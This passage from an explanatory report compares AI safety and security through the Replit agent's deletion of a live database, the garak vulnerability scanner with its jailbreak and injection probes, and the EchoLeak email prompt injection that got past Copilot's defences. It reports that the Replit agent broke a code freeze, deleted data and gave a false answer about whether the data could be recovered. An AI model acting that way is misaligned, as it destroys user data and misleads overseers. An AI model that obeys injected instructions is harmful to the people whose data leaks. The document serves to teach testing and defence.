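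*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), published by the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI security company Lakera, considers threat and harm together. It defines safety as preventing unacceptable outcomes to people, organisations or society, "whether accidental or adversarial". Security is the part of safety that protects the system and its assets from adversarial compromise. It covers the CIA triad plus authenticity (being sure who is acting) and non-repudiation (being able to prove afterwards who did what).

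By that definition, the Replit deletion was a safety failure, not a security failure. It resembles one of their examples, in which a user asks an agent to plan the day efficiently and the agent cancels a doctor's appointment. Their other examples without an attacker include a research agent that makes up numbers for a medical report and a résumé-sorting agent that rejects applicants from a protected minority.

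Ghosh and colleagues pair security failures with the safety harms that follow from them. For example, prompt injection may lead an agent to take a dangerous action, and corrupted memory may lead it to base decisions on a false history. The pairing is useful because it records both the cause and the result, whereas a single label would record only one.

They define security by threat, but when they list what can go wrong in an agent, they drift towards defining it by effect. Their list of security risks includes coordination errors, which they elsewhere give as an example of a hazard without an adversary. They also name infinite agent loops and agents that exhaust resources while pursuing the wrong goal as threats to availability, though neither needs an attacker. Later they say they will use "safety" and "security" interchangeably.

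### Four cases and three definitions

The table below puts one case in each combination of threat and harm.

| | Harm to systems and data | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker present** | EchoLeak, a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hateful or dangerous answers that a jailbreak produces, as in the MLCommons benchmarks |
| **No attacker** | Replit's agent deletes a live database | Chatbots give voters wrong answers about voting |

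The columns refer to what the failure damages first. Failures of every kind usually end up harming people, since the stolen emails and deleted contacts belong to someone.

The definitions classify the four cases as follows.

| Case | By intent: Lin and colleagues | By effect: Red Hat | By threat and harm: Ghosh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Security | Security | Security, within safety |
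| Jailbroken answers | Security | Not security, unless the answer also harms data or a system | Security failure that causes a safety harm |
| Replit's deletion | Safety | Security | Safety only |
| Wrong voting answers | Safety | Not security | Safety only |

They agree that the data theft is a security matter and that the wrong voting answers are not. The disputes concern the other two cases. (Microsoft's own rules on what counts as a security bug draw yet another line.)

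Jailbroken answers are hard to classify partly because the attacker can be the application's own user and the victim can be someone outside it. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, names three dangers: AI systems that misbehave without any adversary, inputs that attackers construct to control the result, and attackers who use AI to produce misleading or dangerous content. The user who gets the bank's assistant to write a scam email fits both of the last two categories, and the people he defrauds may never have heard of the bank.

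Much of the disagreement about Replit's deletion disappears if one separates the event from the weakness behind it. The event was an accident. An attack needs an attacker, and calling the deletion one would send investigators looking for an intruder who didn't exist. The weakness was that the agent had permission to write to live data. It existed before 17 July, and anyone able to plant instructions in the agent's input could have exploited it. NIST's usual definition of a vulnerability includes weaknesses that an accident could trigger, so it fits this one well. Even Lin and colleagues could call it a vulnerability, since an adversary could have used it. A security team can therefore have a vulnerability to fix even when there was no attacker.

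### Reasons to keep the tasks apart

Lin and colleagues want separate terms for safety and security because the work differs. They compare safety to the structural engineering that keeps a building from falling down, and security to the locks that keep burglars out. Neither makes up for a lack of the other. Their safety methods include alignment with human values, confidence thresholds and bias reduction, while their security methods include access control, input sanitisation and training against adversarial inputs. They also expect regulation to differ, with safety rules focusing on tests before release and security rules on cybersecurity standards and incident response.

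The Replit case shows that one kind of test can easily find a failure that another is likely to miss. Suppose the agent breaks a code freeze in 2 of every 1,000 ordinary sessions. A scan that sends it 500 prompt injections would not measure this rate. Ten ordinary sessions would probably not reveal the problem either, because the chance that all ten are clean is 0.998¹⁰, or about 98 percent. Testers would need about 1,500 realistic sessions, on a copy of the app, for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one violation. Security engineers could have found the missing barrier in minutes, without running the model, by checking whether the agent's account could write to the live database.

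A further reason is that work that merges the tasks on paper can still concentrate on attacks. Ghosh and colleagues define safety to include accidents, but the dataset from their case study of a research assistant consists almost entirely of attacks. Of its 10,796 recorded runs, only 400, or about 4 percent, were benign. The runs are split into a security half and a safety half, and even the safety half concentrates on attempts to provoke harmful content. The dataset may have suited their purpose, but the assistant's owner could learn little from it about how often the assistant invents a number when someone asks an honest question. OWASP's testing checklists also cover attacks more than accidents.

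### Reasons to join them

The order of events at Replit is the strongest evidence for evaluating security and hallucination together. The agent deleted data, then gave a false answer about whether it could be recovered. If Lemkin had believed that answer and given up, a brief loss of availability would have become permanent. He told Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged it. Yet an evaluator would score the answer as a hallucination about a product feature, on a par with a wrong price. A security team would have missed this threat to recovery if it ignored hallucination, and a team measuring hallucination would have rated the answer's severity far too low unless it asked what users do with the answers.

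Security and safety failures can each lead to the other. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an attacker hijacks a self-driving car and crashes it, so a security breach causes a safety failure. Attackers can also exploit a model's predictable bias to spread disinformation, or extract data from a model that accepts what it is told too readily. Training a model to resist attacks may make it less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs, so one team could improve its own figures while worsening another's without anybody noticing.

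Lin and colleagues draw here on a 2024 preprint by Qi and colleagues, *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. According to Lin and colleagues, Qi and colleagues found that the two fields had developed separately and lacked agreed definitions. Qi and colleagues argue that security is often a precondition for safety, because an attacker can disable the filters meant to keep answers safe. They also point out that industries such as aviation and nuclear power often distinguish accidents from malicious acts and deal with both. They argue for managing the risks together, which still allows separate terms and tests.

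That seems the right compromise for an application like the bank's assistant. The bank should keep its attack scans and error measurements separate, because a combined score would mean nothing. But it should record every failure in one place, noting what was damaged, whether anyone attacked, and which fix would have prevented it. Someone also has to be responsible for failures like Replit's. Otherwise the security team may decline them because there was no attacker, and the people who evaluate answers may decline them because database permissions aren't their job.

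### Are frontier "safety" frameworks really about security?

In November 2026 Singhal, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, extended the dispute to the largest AI developers. These companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commit the company to safeguards once a model crosses them. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) argues that the frameworks are closer to security than to safety.

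He takes his definition of safety from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard, which defines it as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where current social values determine what people will tolerate. For security he uses a common definition in computing. A policy divides the possible states of a system into authorised and unauthorised ones, and any entry into an unauthorised state is a breach. From these he derives three contrasts:

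- **Reference.** Safety answers to the risk that a society will accept. Security answers to a policy that the owner writes.
- **Scope.** Safety belongs to the whole system, including the people who use it and the misuse one can foresee. Security protects the boundaries in the policy, often those of a single component.
- **End state.** Safety work can stop, at least for a time, once the remaining risk is tolerable. Security against an adversary who adapts has no such resting point, only criteria that the owner chooses.

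Singhal finds that the frameworks resemble security on each count. The developer writes the thresholds, applies them mainly to the model, and judges success by whether the model stays within bounds. A developer could fully satisfy its own framework while the system in which people use the model remains unsafe. He grants that restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can reduce real risk, but argues that this doesn't show the remaining risk is acceptable.

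The point about who sets the standard is persuasive, but the reclassification is less so because safety engineers also work with boundaries. A speed limit, for example, draws a clear line between permitted and forbidden states to prevent injuries. Singhal's definition of security would also cover much of what testers now call safety evaluation. The bank's instructions require a polite tone, so an insulting answer would put the system in an unauthorised state and count as a breach. Singhal presents his contrasts as analytical tools suited to these frameworks, not as fixed borders between disciplines, and they are more useful when read that way.

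Under his definition, whether the Replit deletion was a breach depends on whose policy counts. Lemkin's policy forbade all changes, so the deletion was a breach even without an attacker. But the permissions Replit had set allowed the agent to write to the database, and by that policy the command was authorised. The gap between the two policies is arguably the best description of what went wrong.

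Singhal also objects to the phrase "went rogue", which Lemkin and several headlines used to describe the agent. He argues that it presents a gap in human judgment as an act of the machine. People at Replit had decided to keep test and live data together and to let the agent write to both, and they later reversed those decisions. Saying only that the agent rebelled would leave out these decisions, which Replit could change.

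### The dispute in institutions

In 2025 the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, according to Singhal, refocused it on national security and crime. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) reported a concern about such moves. A broad definition of safety could cover dangerous content and inaccurate technical guidance, whereas a narrow one might leave out bias in AI decisions. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. Its author saw no point in arguing over the name.

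Whether a failure is called a security failure matters if the name determines what gets tested. None of the three definitions above covers wrong answers about voting or a résumé tool that is biased without anyone having attacked it. An organization that tested only for security, under any of these definitions, would not test for either problem.

The disagreement between the AI safety and cybersecurity communities continued in October 2026. In TIME that month, Booth's *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (2026) described their clash over how to keep increasingly powerful AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe. Singhal's complaint about the frameworks is also about who decides, since developers currently determine how much risk is tolerable.

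## The garak scanner: how automated vulnerability scanning works and how often it errs

NVIDIA maintains a free program called garak (Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit) and describes it as an "LLM vulnerability scanner". That label uses "vulnerability" loosely, because some of garak's tests try to draw out slurs or false claims, which most of the definitions above would not count as security failures.

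Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare garak to Nmap, a tool that maps a computer network by sending data to its machines and analysing the replies. Similarly, garak sends prompts to a language model and analyses its answers.

### One scan, from the prompt to the report

Suppose the bank wants to know whether a customer can get a forbidden phrase past its filters by encoding it, for example in Base64, a standard way of writing text as letters, digits and a few symbols. Many language models can read Base64, but a filter that searches for particular words will miss a phrase encoded in it.

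The scan begins with the generator, which connects garak to the system under test. It logs in, sends prompts and collects answers. The bank gives its assistant's web address in a short file, and garak then tests the whole application, including the system instructions, filters and tools. The bank could connect garak directly to the rented model instead, but that scan would not test the filters.

Garak takes its prompts from probes, each of which tests for one kind of failure. Version 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes. The Base64 probe, for example, tests whether the assistant can be made to say an encoded phrase in plain text. By default, garak collects five answers to each prompt, because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time.

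A buff is an optional step that alters the prompts before the generator sends them. It might paraphrase, lowercase or translate them. With a translation buff, the bank could test whether filters that work in English also work in Zulu.

A detector then checks every answer for the failure, in this case by looking for the decoded phrase. Each probe specifies its detectors, and several can check the same answers. (A detector is what other testers call an evaluator. Confusingly, garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* also lists a component named "evaluator", which only converts the detectors' judgments into pass and fail results.)

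garak writes the results to three files. The first records every prompt, answer and judgment. The second, the hit log, contains only the attempts that a detector scored as successful, and the third is a web page with a summary. On screen, garak marks a test as failed if even one answer was a hit. In a sample scan from the documentation of garak, 17 of 20 answers passed a keyword check for insults about mental disability, which gives a failure rate of 15 percent. With only 20 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 38 percent. According to garak's *Reporting*, the program calculates such margins only when it has at least 30 results.

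The web page also gives each result two grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). One is based on the share of answers that passed. The other compares that share with the results of a set of recent models, using a Z-score, which is the distance from the average in standard deviations:

Z = (pass rate − average pass rate of the comparison models) ÷ their standard deviation

Suppose the comparison models pass 40 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the bank's assistant passes 55 percent. Its Z-score is +1.5, which is much better than average according to garak's *Calibration*, although 45 percent of the attacks still worked. The relative grade could help the bank choose between models to rent, but it is a poor guide to whether the assistant is ready for customers, because other models' results don't affect whether a fraudster's attack on the assistant succeeds.

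When garak combines grades, it takes the lowest, so that averaging doesn't hide a serious failure. It can also produce a single number for the whole run, but garak's documentation warns that this number is "lossy and difficult to make comparable". Derczynski and colleagues go further and call it pointless to treat garak's results as a benchmark, since users can change what each run contains.

### Fixed attacks and attacks written by a model

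Many of garak's probes use fixed attacks, lists of prompts that people or programs wrote in advance. These take few resources to run, and the bank can send the same list before and after a repair to see what changed. But they become less useful once they are public, because developers train their models to resist them and the prompts may end up in the training data by accident. Derczynski and colleagues call this dataset rot, in which scores keep improving while less and less of the dataset resembles current attacks.

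Alternatively, another model can write the attacks during the scan. In garak's atkgen probe, an attacking model writes each message in response to the target's last answer. Derczynski and colleagues built the attacker by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on conversations in which people had got a model to give toxic answers. It drew toxic text from all seven models they tested, at rates from 1.0 percent for GPT-3.5 to 26.7 percent for OPT 6.7B.

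Those rates are out of date, and some of the differences between models meant little even when they were measured. GPT-4 had a rate of 2.9 percent, but each model gave at most roughly 100 answers, so the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is about two answers. The attacker's training conversations were also public, and developers had used them to make models safer. Derczynski and colleagues therefore designed garak to save its successful attacks, so that users can retrain the attacker on them.

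Some probes fall between the two types because an algorithm writes the attacks, but garak stores them and reuses them against new targets. In NVIDIA's list of probes for an earlier version, the stored attacks from three such algorithms run by default, while the live versions are off. A default scan therefore mostly tests the bank's assistant against existing attacks, some of which were tuned to other models.

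Other scanners rely more on attacks generated during the scan. Giskard, from a French company of the same name, takes a description of the application and has one model write safety requirements for it and another write attacks on those requirements. Microsoft's PyRIT can run a long conversation in which one model attacks, the target answers, and a third model judges whether to continue. Both can tailor attacks to the application, such as questions about overdrafts and account numbers for a bank's assistant, that a general list would not contain. But two runs may use different attacks, so a lower attack success rate in March than in February could mean either that the assistant improved or that the attacks were weaker.

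### How string matching and model evaluators go wrong

The simplest evaluators search an answer for particular words. This works well when the tester controls what counts as success, as with the bank's dummy balance of $48,213.77, but less well when success can take many forms. For example, some old jailbreaks tell the model to play an unrestricted character and begin its answers with the character's name in brackets, and garak has a detector that looks for that marker. The detector misses restricted answers that lack the marker and flags harmless answers that include it.

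Classifiers, models trained to recognise one type of text, can detect toxicity without a word list. Scanners can also use a general language model to judge the answer, and NVIDIA's *View Probes and Other Plugins* now lists a detector of this kind for garak.

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) reports odd mistakes from both approaches. A string rule in Giskard treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed an answer in which the model said it was willing to produce unethical content. A garak rule missed a successful attack because the answer lacked a colon.

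The model evaluators made different mistakes. In one test, the target gave both a refusal and tips for hiding one's tracks online. The evaluator mentioned the tips in its explanation but classified the whole reply as a refusal because it contained one. In another test, a Giskard target properly refused to help with hacking a school's computers. The evaluator marked the refusal as a failure because Giskard had generated a requirement that answers include a way for users to report problems, even though the target's description ruled that out.

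When a string rule fails, an engineer can at least trace the failure to a line of code. Giskard and PyRIT prompt their evaluator model to explain each judgment, which helps a person spot errors, though the explanation may not describe how the model reached the judgment.

### Which probes concern security

The table sorts some of garak's modules (groups of related probes) by the failure they test for. It draws on garak's current list and on NVIDIA's older list, which gives each probe's goal.

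| Failure | Modules | Examples of what the probes test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on instructions, data or connected software | promptinject, latentinjection, encoding, leakreplay, sysprompt_extraction, web_injection, exploitation | Whether instructions hidden in a report take over the answer; whether the model repeats its training data; whether its output could carry an attack into a database |
| Misuse | dan, tap, phrasing, malwaregen | Whether a jailbreak overrides the developer's restrictions; whether the model writes malicious code |
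| Toxicity | realtoxicityprompts, continuation, atkgen, most of lmrc | Whether the model produces slurs, bullying or sexual content |
| Bias | Part of donotanswer | Whether the model answers discriminatory or hateful requests |
| False statements | misleading, snowball, packagehallucination | Whether the model accepts a false claim, invents a flight route or recommends software that doesn't exist |

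Most of garak's default probes test for attacks and misuse. In NVIDIA's older list, 76 probes run by default. Judging by their goals, nine of these concern toxicity and eight concern false statements, together 22 percent of the total. The only probe about discrimination is off by default, as are the separate probes for insults, threats and attacks on people's identity.

The biggest gap is bias, because none of the goals in that list involves comparing how a model treats two groups of people. The latentinjection module has a probe that uses résumés, but it tests whether an applicant can hide instructions in one. A hiring tool could get a perfect score on that probe and still rank equally qualified applicants differently by name.

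Several probes belong in more than one row. The package probes ask for ordinary code and check whether the packages it imports exist. Inventing a package is a factual error, but it becomes a security problem when an attacker registers the name, as in OWASP's scenario. The grandma module uses a single technique, asking the model to play a kindly grandmother, to try to elicit different kinds of harmful output, from slurs to Windows product keys.

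The label "vulnerability scanner" therefore fits garak's method better than the problems it tests for. Even its toxicity probes scan for failures, using prompts chosen to provoke them and reporting how many succeed. These probes could show the bank that someone can make its assistant use a slur, but not how often the assistant demeans customers who ask about overdraft fees. No general probe checks whether the assistant states those fees correctly. A clean garak report is thus weak evidence about interaction risk, whichever probes the bank ran.

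The label also overstates how much of an application's security garak tests. Derczynski and colleagues wrote in 2024 that garak did not deal with problems in the wider system, such as insufficient access controls. The current version can test applications that use tools and has a module for attacking agents, but it still works by sending prompts and checking the responses, so it might never find the bank's missing ownership check.

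Derczynski and colleagues argue that security should cover error and accident as well as malice. They also hold that an output counts as a failure only if it violates a policy set by the application's owner. If the owner has no policy on slurs, they write, a slur from the model "may be bad form" but isn't a security issue. The drawback, as with Singhal's similar definition, is that an application can't have bias failures if its owner never thought about bias.

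garak's developers are now working on a more useful distinction. In garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)*, they separate an attack's technique from its intent, which is the behaviour it is meant to produce. The grandmother role-play is a technique, and producing hate speech is an intent. They also want to record what the model does when nobody uses a technique at all. If the bank's assistant gave out product keys to anyone who asked, a jailbreak that obtained one would have achieved nothing, and the bank should change the assistant's normal behaviour before worrying about grandmothers. As of July 2026 the developers described this feature as experimental and incomplete.

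### Four scanners compared in 2024

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval against the same four models in the second half of 2024: Llama 3 8B, Command-R, Mistral Small and GPT-4o. CyberSecEval mainly tests whether a model writes insecure or malicious code. The comparison used about 5,000 prompts, nearly three quarters of them from garak. Each scanner scored the answers with its own evaluator, and the researchers labelled 1,045 attacks and answers by hand to measure how often those evaluators were wrong.

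Their jailbreak results for GPT-4o show how much a success rate depends on the scanner.

| Scanner | Jailbreak prompts | Reported success rate | Evaluator's margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55.0% | 16.8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 48.6% | 14.3% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 7.8% | 3.1% |

A company that used only Giskard would have thought GPT-4o fairly resistant to jailbreaks, while garak would have made it seem highly vulnerable. The evaluators' errors probably don't explain the gap, since garak's rate would still be about 38 percent after subtracting the whole margin of error. Most of the difference must come from the attacks. Brokman and colleagues conclude that the scanners built on fixed attacks were more effective, and these figures support that. But the live attacks depended on how the testers set up the attacking models, some of which they had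 to configure themselves, so a better attacking model might have reversed the result.

The reliability results were the opposite, with PyRIT's model evaluators making the smallest errors overall and garak the largest. garak's worst margin of error was 26 percent, on one group of tests against Command-R, which Brokman and colleagues equate to a 37 percent error rate in detecting successful attacks. For jailbreaks, its margins ranged from 11 to 17 percent.

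The 37 percent figure comes from a group of tests for which the labelled garak data consisted of only 90 prompts from two modules, one of which checks whether a model goes along with a false claim. garak's worst measured error therefore seems to come partly from a test for false statements, which are especially hard to detect with a list of words. The smallest margins also call for caution. Brokman and colleagues give PyRIT's evaluator a margin of 0.01 percent for jailbreaks on Command-R, but they had labelled only 120 PyRIT jailbreaks, far too few to measure an error that small.

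They also left out every answer whose outcome was ambiguous. This made the labels more trustworthy but removed the answers that evaluators are most likely to get wrong, so error rates in a real scan may well be higher.

Brokman and colleagues proposed that regulators set a minimum accuracy for evaluators. If a scanner's evaluator was less accurate than that for some type of vulnerability, the scanner would not qualify as a test for it, however many attacks of that type it contained. The rule is sensible because a long list of probes looks like good coverage even when nobody knows whether the detectors work.

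The 2024 ranking no longer describes the current tools. Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* shows that PyRIT now has encoding tests modelled on garak's, and garak has gained a model evaluator. garak's developers have also begun to measure detector error. According to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, they compare a detector's judgments with labelled answers and calculate its precision, the share of its hits that are real, and its recall, the share of real hits that it finds. They combine the two in an F1 score:

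F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

When garak has error figures for a detector, it widens the margin of error around the attack success rate to account for them. The developers have not evaluated every detector, though, and garak calculates the margins for the rest as if they made no errors. A narrow margin in a garak report could therefore mean that the result is precise, or only that nobody has evaluated the detector. The labels used to evaluate detectors also come partly from language models, which may miss some of the same things the detectors miss.

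### What a 37 percent error does to a scan

Suppose the bank makes 1,000 attempts on its assistant and 100 actually succeed. Suppose also that the evaluator misses 37 percent of the successes (one reading of garak's worst case) and wrongly flags 5 percent of the failures (an illustrative figure).

| | Evaluator reports success | Evaluator reports failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 63 | 37 | 100 |
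| Attack failed | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The scanner reports 108 successes, or 10.8 percent, which is close to the true 10 percent only because the 45 false alarms happen to roughly offset the 37 misses. Of the reported successes, 42 percent are false, so the evaluator's precision is 0.58. Its recall is 0.63, which gives an F1 score of 0.61, just enough for "good", the second-highest tier on garak's scale.

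Suppose the bank repairs the assistant so that only 10 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The evaluator finds about 6 of them and raises about 50 false alarms. The reported rate falls only to 5.6 percent, so a repair that eliminated nine tenths of the successful attempts appears to have eliminated half. Nearly 90 percent of the reported successes are now false. As a system improves, false alarms make up a growing share of its scan results, and an engineer who spends a week investigating them may stop reading the reports.

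If the bank knows both error rates, it can correct the total:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

For the first scan this gives (0.108 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.37 − 0.05) = 0.058 ÷ 0.58 = 0.10, the right answer. That may be all the bank needs for a safety evaluation, where it wants to know how many answers are bad. In a scan it also needs to know which attacks worked so that it can fix the weaknesses they exploited, and the formula can't identify those attacks.

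A person can read the 108 flagged answers in an afternoon and discard the false ones. The 37 missed successes are harder to find because they are scattered among the 892 answers that the scanner passed. If the bank read 100 of those 892 at random, it would find about 4 missed successes, enough to show that the evaluator misses some, and it could then look at what they have in common. Derczynski and colleagues expected that testers might have to label answers separately for each model, because models phrase their answers differently.

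A miss matters less when many attempts exploit the same weakness, because the evaluator has several chances to detect it. If five attempts succeed and the evaluator has a 37 percent chance of missing each one, the chance that it misses all five is 0.37⁵, or about 0.7 percent, provided the misses are independent. But a rule that requires a colon will fail on every answer without one, so the weakness could stay hidden however many attempts the bank makes.

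### Why 1 percent means different things in the two tests

An attack that works 1 percent of the time has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, and about a 95 percent chance in 300. The general formula is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that each attempt succeeds and n is the number of attempts. A fraudster with a script might make 300 attempts in a few minutes, and the failed ones would cost him almost nothing.

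An assistant that gets 1 percent of ordinary questions wrong will give 100 × 0.01 = 1 wrong answer per 100 questions on average. The arithmetic is really the same in both cases, since the chance that at least one of those 100 customers gets a wrong answer is also 63 percent. But the fraudster needs only one success, and can use what he learned on the next account. The 100 customers mostly ask for themselves. Ninety-nine get a correct answer, and the bank can apologise to the other one and refund her 12 dollars. The average is a fair summary of the harm to customers, but it badly understates the danger from the fraudster. (The difference shrinks when a single error is a disaster. Nobody would have comforted Lemkin with the number of sessions in which Replit's agent hadn't deleted his database.)

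garak now reports a figure that takes repeated attempts into account. Its documentation calls the figure hit@k, the average chance that a prompt succeeds at least once in k attempts. It uses a formula that researchers first applied to tests of code-writing models. If a prompt received n answers and c of them were hits, the estimate is:

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With one hit in five answers, hit@2 is 1 − 6 ÷ 10, or 40 percent.

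Hit@5 also helps show whether attempts are independent. Suppose the bank sends five prompts five times each and gets five hits in 25 answers, an attack success rate of 20 percent. If every prompt worked once, hit@5 is 100 percent, and an attacker can succeed by repeating a prompt that failed at first. If one prompt worked all five times and the others never did, hit@5 is only 20 percent. Repeating a failed prompt then doesn't help, but an attacker who finds the one that works will succeed every time. The bank should treat the second result as at least as serious as the first, despite its lower hit@5.

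The 63 percent figure can therefore be too high or too low. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, 100 repetitions are no better than one. The bank might also lock an account after ten suspicious messages, cutting the attempts short. But an attacker who learns from each refusal, as the live attack models do, improves his odds as he goes. Attempts in a single conversation also influence one another, since the model receives the earlier messages along with the new one.

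As long as customers keep asking the same mix of ordinary questions, the assistant will average one wrong answer per 100 whether or not its errors are independent. But the errors may come in clusters. If the only wrong page in the fee schedule is the one on transfers to Canada, and 1 percent of questions are about that page, the assistant will get all of those questions wrong and the rest right. If the bank then advertises these transfers and 30 percent of questions are about them, the error rate will rise from 1 percent to about 30 percent, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

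## EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot: data theft without toxic or false answers

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that searches an employee's emails, files and chats for material relevant to her question and passes what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, found a flaw they named EchoLeak, which let an outsider steal data from Copilot by sending an employee one email. She didn't have to open it or click on anything, and the answer on her screen could still be polite, fair and correct.

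### Discovery, fix and harm

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, compiled a timeline from public sources. Aim reported the flaw privately to Microsoft in January. Microsoft had begun repairs by April and finished them in May, so the flaw stayed open for about four months after the report. On 11 June Microsoft published an advisory under the number CVE-2025-32711, and Aim published its findings. (A CVE number is a public reference number for a vulnerability.)

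Microsoft gave the flaw a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), described an "AI command injection" that let an unauthorized attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft added that customers did not need to do anything, because it had already fixed the flaw on its own servers, and that nobody had exploited it.

The discoverers' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), also reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft probably based this on its own records, and a customer would have found it hard to check. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image.

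Ravia calls EchoLeak the first known zero-click AI vulnerability. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. That claim is too strong, because the researchers showed that the theft was possible, but no one is known to have committed it. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog post on Ravia's article, Willison describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The earlier attacks he describes required the user to click a link.

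### How an outsider's email reached private data

Copilot searched an employee's mailbox to answer her questions, and anyone who knew her address could send her an email. The search could therefore retrieve an attacker's email along with internal documents, and the model received all of it as one text. This is indirect prompt injection, like the fraudulent invoice in the bank example.

The model also received private data. According to Ravia, the attack could have leaked anything in the model's context, including the conversation so far and whatever Copilot had fetched from the employee's mail, files and Teams chats. Finally, the application could automatically contact an outside server when it displayed an answer, and that request could carry the data.

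Willison calls this combination of private data, malicious input and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". The theft fails if any one of them is missing. Without the email, the model doesn't receive the attacker's instructions, without private data there is nothing worth stealing, and without a way to send it out, the data stays on the employee's screen.

EchoLeak was a flaw in the system as a whole. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026) attributes it to the agent's inability to tell a user's prompts from retrieved text. The model did have that weakness, but it would have had nothing to leak in an application with no private data. Customers want Copilot to read mail, search files and show web content, and a team that tested each feature separately might have found nothing wrong.

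Microsoft had expected attacks of this kind, but the researchers got past all three of its defenses: a classifier to catch injections, a filter on links in the answers, and a list of the servers the application could contact.

Ravia calls the underlying problem an "LLM scope violation". Untrusted input directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent, much as a program with few permissions might get a more privileged program to read a file for it. He thinks the term "prompt injection" is too broad to guide defences. He compares it to "buffer overflow", a family of software flaws, where naming one particular kind helped engineers develop a specific protection against it. The argument is reasonable, though Aim also sells a product that it says blocks scope violations.

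In terms of the CIA triad, EchoLeak threatened confidentiality. It did not affect availability, since Copilot kept working. Ravia writes that the attack completely compromised the integrity of Copilot's data, but this is hard to support because the attack altered no records. The case for an integrity violation is stronger under the wider definition of Vassilev and colleagues, which includes system output that serves the attacker's purpose.

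### Why tests of the answers would have passed

Suppose the bank's staff use an assistant with the same flaw. A confidential file states that the bank will offer 40 million dollars for a smaller rival, and an outsider has sent an email with instructions for the assistant. An employee asks when the quarterly report is due. The assistant correctly answers 14 March, but in the background the 40 million dollar figure goes to the outsider's server.

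A toxicity classifier reads the answer, finds a polite sentence about a deadline, and passes it. To test for bias, the bank puts the same question from employees with local-sounding and foreign-sounding names. Everyone gets the right date in the same tone, so the difference between the groups is zero. (Everyone's data also leaks at the same rate.)

The bank checks factual accuracy by comparing the date with the reporting calendar, and the date matches. Checking the stolen figure for accuracy would not help either, because the theft only works if the figure is correct, and a hallucinated offer of 70 million dollars would have put the bank at less risk.

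OWASP's three checks for applications that search documents come a little closer to detecting this attack. The answer would pass the checks for groundedness and answer relevance, but the context relevance check might flag an outsider's email retrieved for a question about a deadline. It would do so only if the email looked irrelevant, and an attacker has good reason to make it look relevant.

All this assumes that the malicious email was in the mailbox during the tests. In an ordinary safety evaluation, testers would ask 2,000 realistic questions of an assistant with a clean mailbox, so the attack would never begin. To find EchoLeak, they would have needed to include a malicious email and use an evaluator that checks for data theft.

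### A test that would have found it

The test has to cover the path from the incoming email to the outgoing request:

1. Create a test account with ordinary emails and files, and put a made-up secret in one file, such as a project name that appears nowhere else.
2. Ask ordinary questions from that account, and record every request that the application or its servers send to the outside.
3. Send the account an email from an external address with instructions for the assistant, then repeat the questions.
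4. Fail the system if the secret appears in any outgoing request, or if the email causes requests that did not occur without it.

The second condition in step 4 matters because an attacker could disguise the data so that a search for the project name would miss it. The testers would also have to repeat both runs many times to see which requests the email caused.

A system can pass this test because its injection classifier catches the testers' emails, even though a cleverer email might have got through. Microsoft's testers could have avoided this by assuming that the attacker would eventually control the model's answer. They could have replaced the model with a small program that always outputs an attacker-chosen answer, then checked whether the application would send data outside. That test doesn't depend on anyone's skill at writing injections, and it gives the same result each time. A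 scanner that only sends prompts and reads the answers could also find part of the problem if it planted the email first and searched the raw answer, including the parts that the user doesn't see.

An even simpler method, which requires no attack, is to draw a diagram of where the assistant's text comes from and where it can go, and mark which sources outsiders control. Reddy and Gujral recommend mapping data flows this way. The diagram would have shown that Copilot had access to outsiders' text, private files and a route to the internet. Similarly, checking the permissions of Replit's agent would have shown that it could write to live data.

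### Limiting data flows or training the model

Design remedies restrict what the application can read, combine and send. Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot should answer from internal sources by default and use external emails only when the user asks for them. The application could also refuse to contact servers not on a short list, or ask the user first. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly included options to keep Copilot from using external communications in certain contexts.

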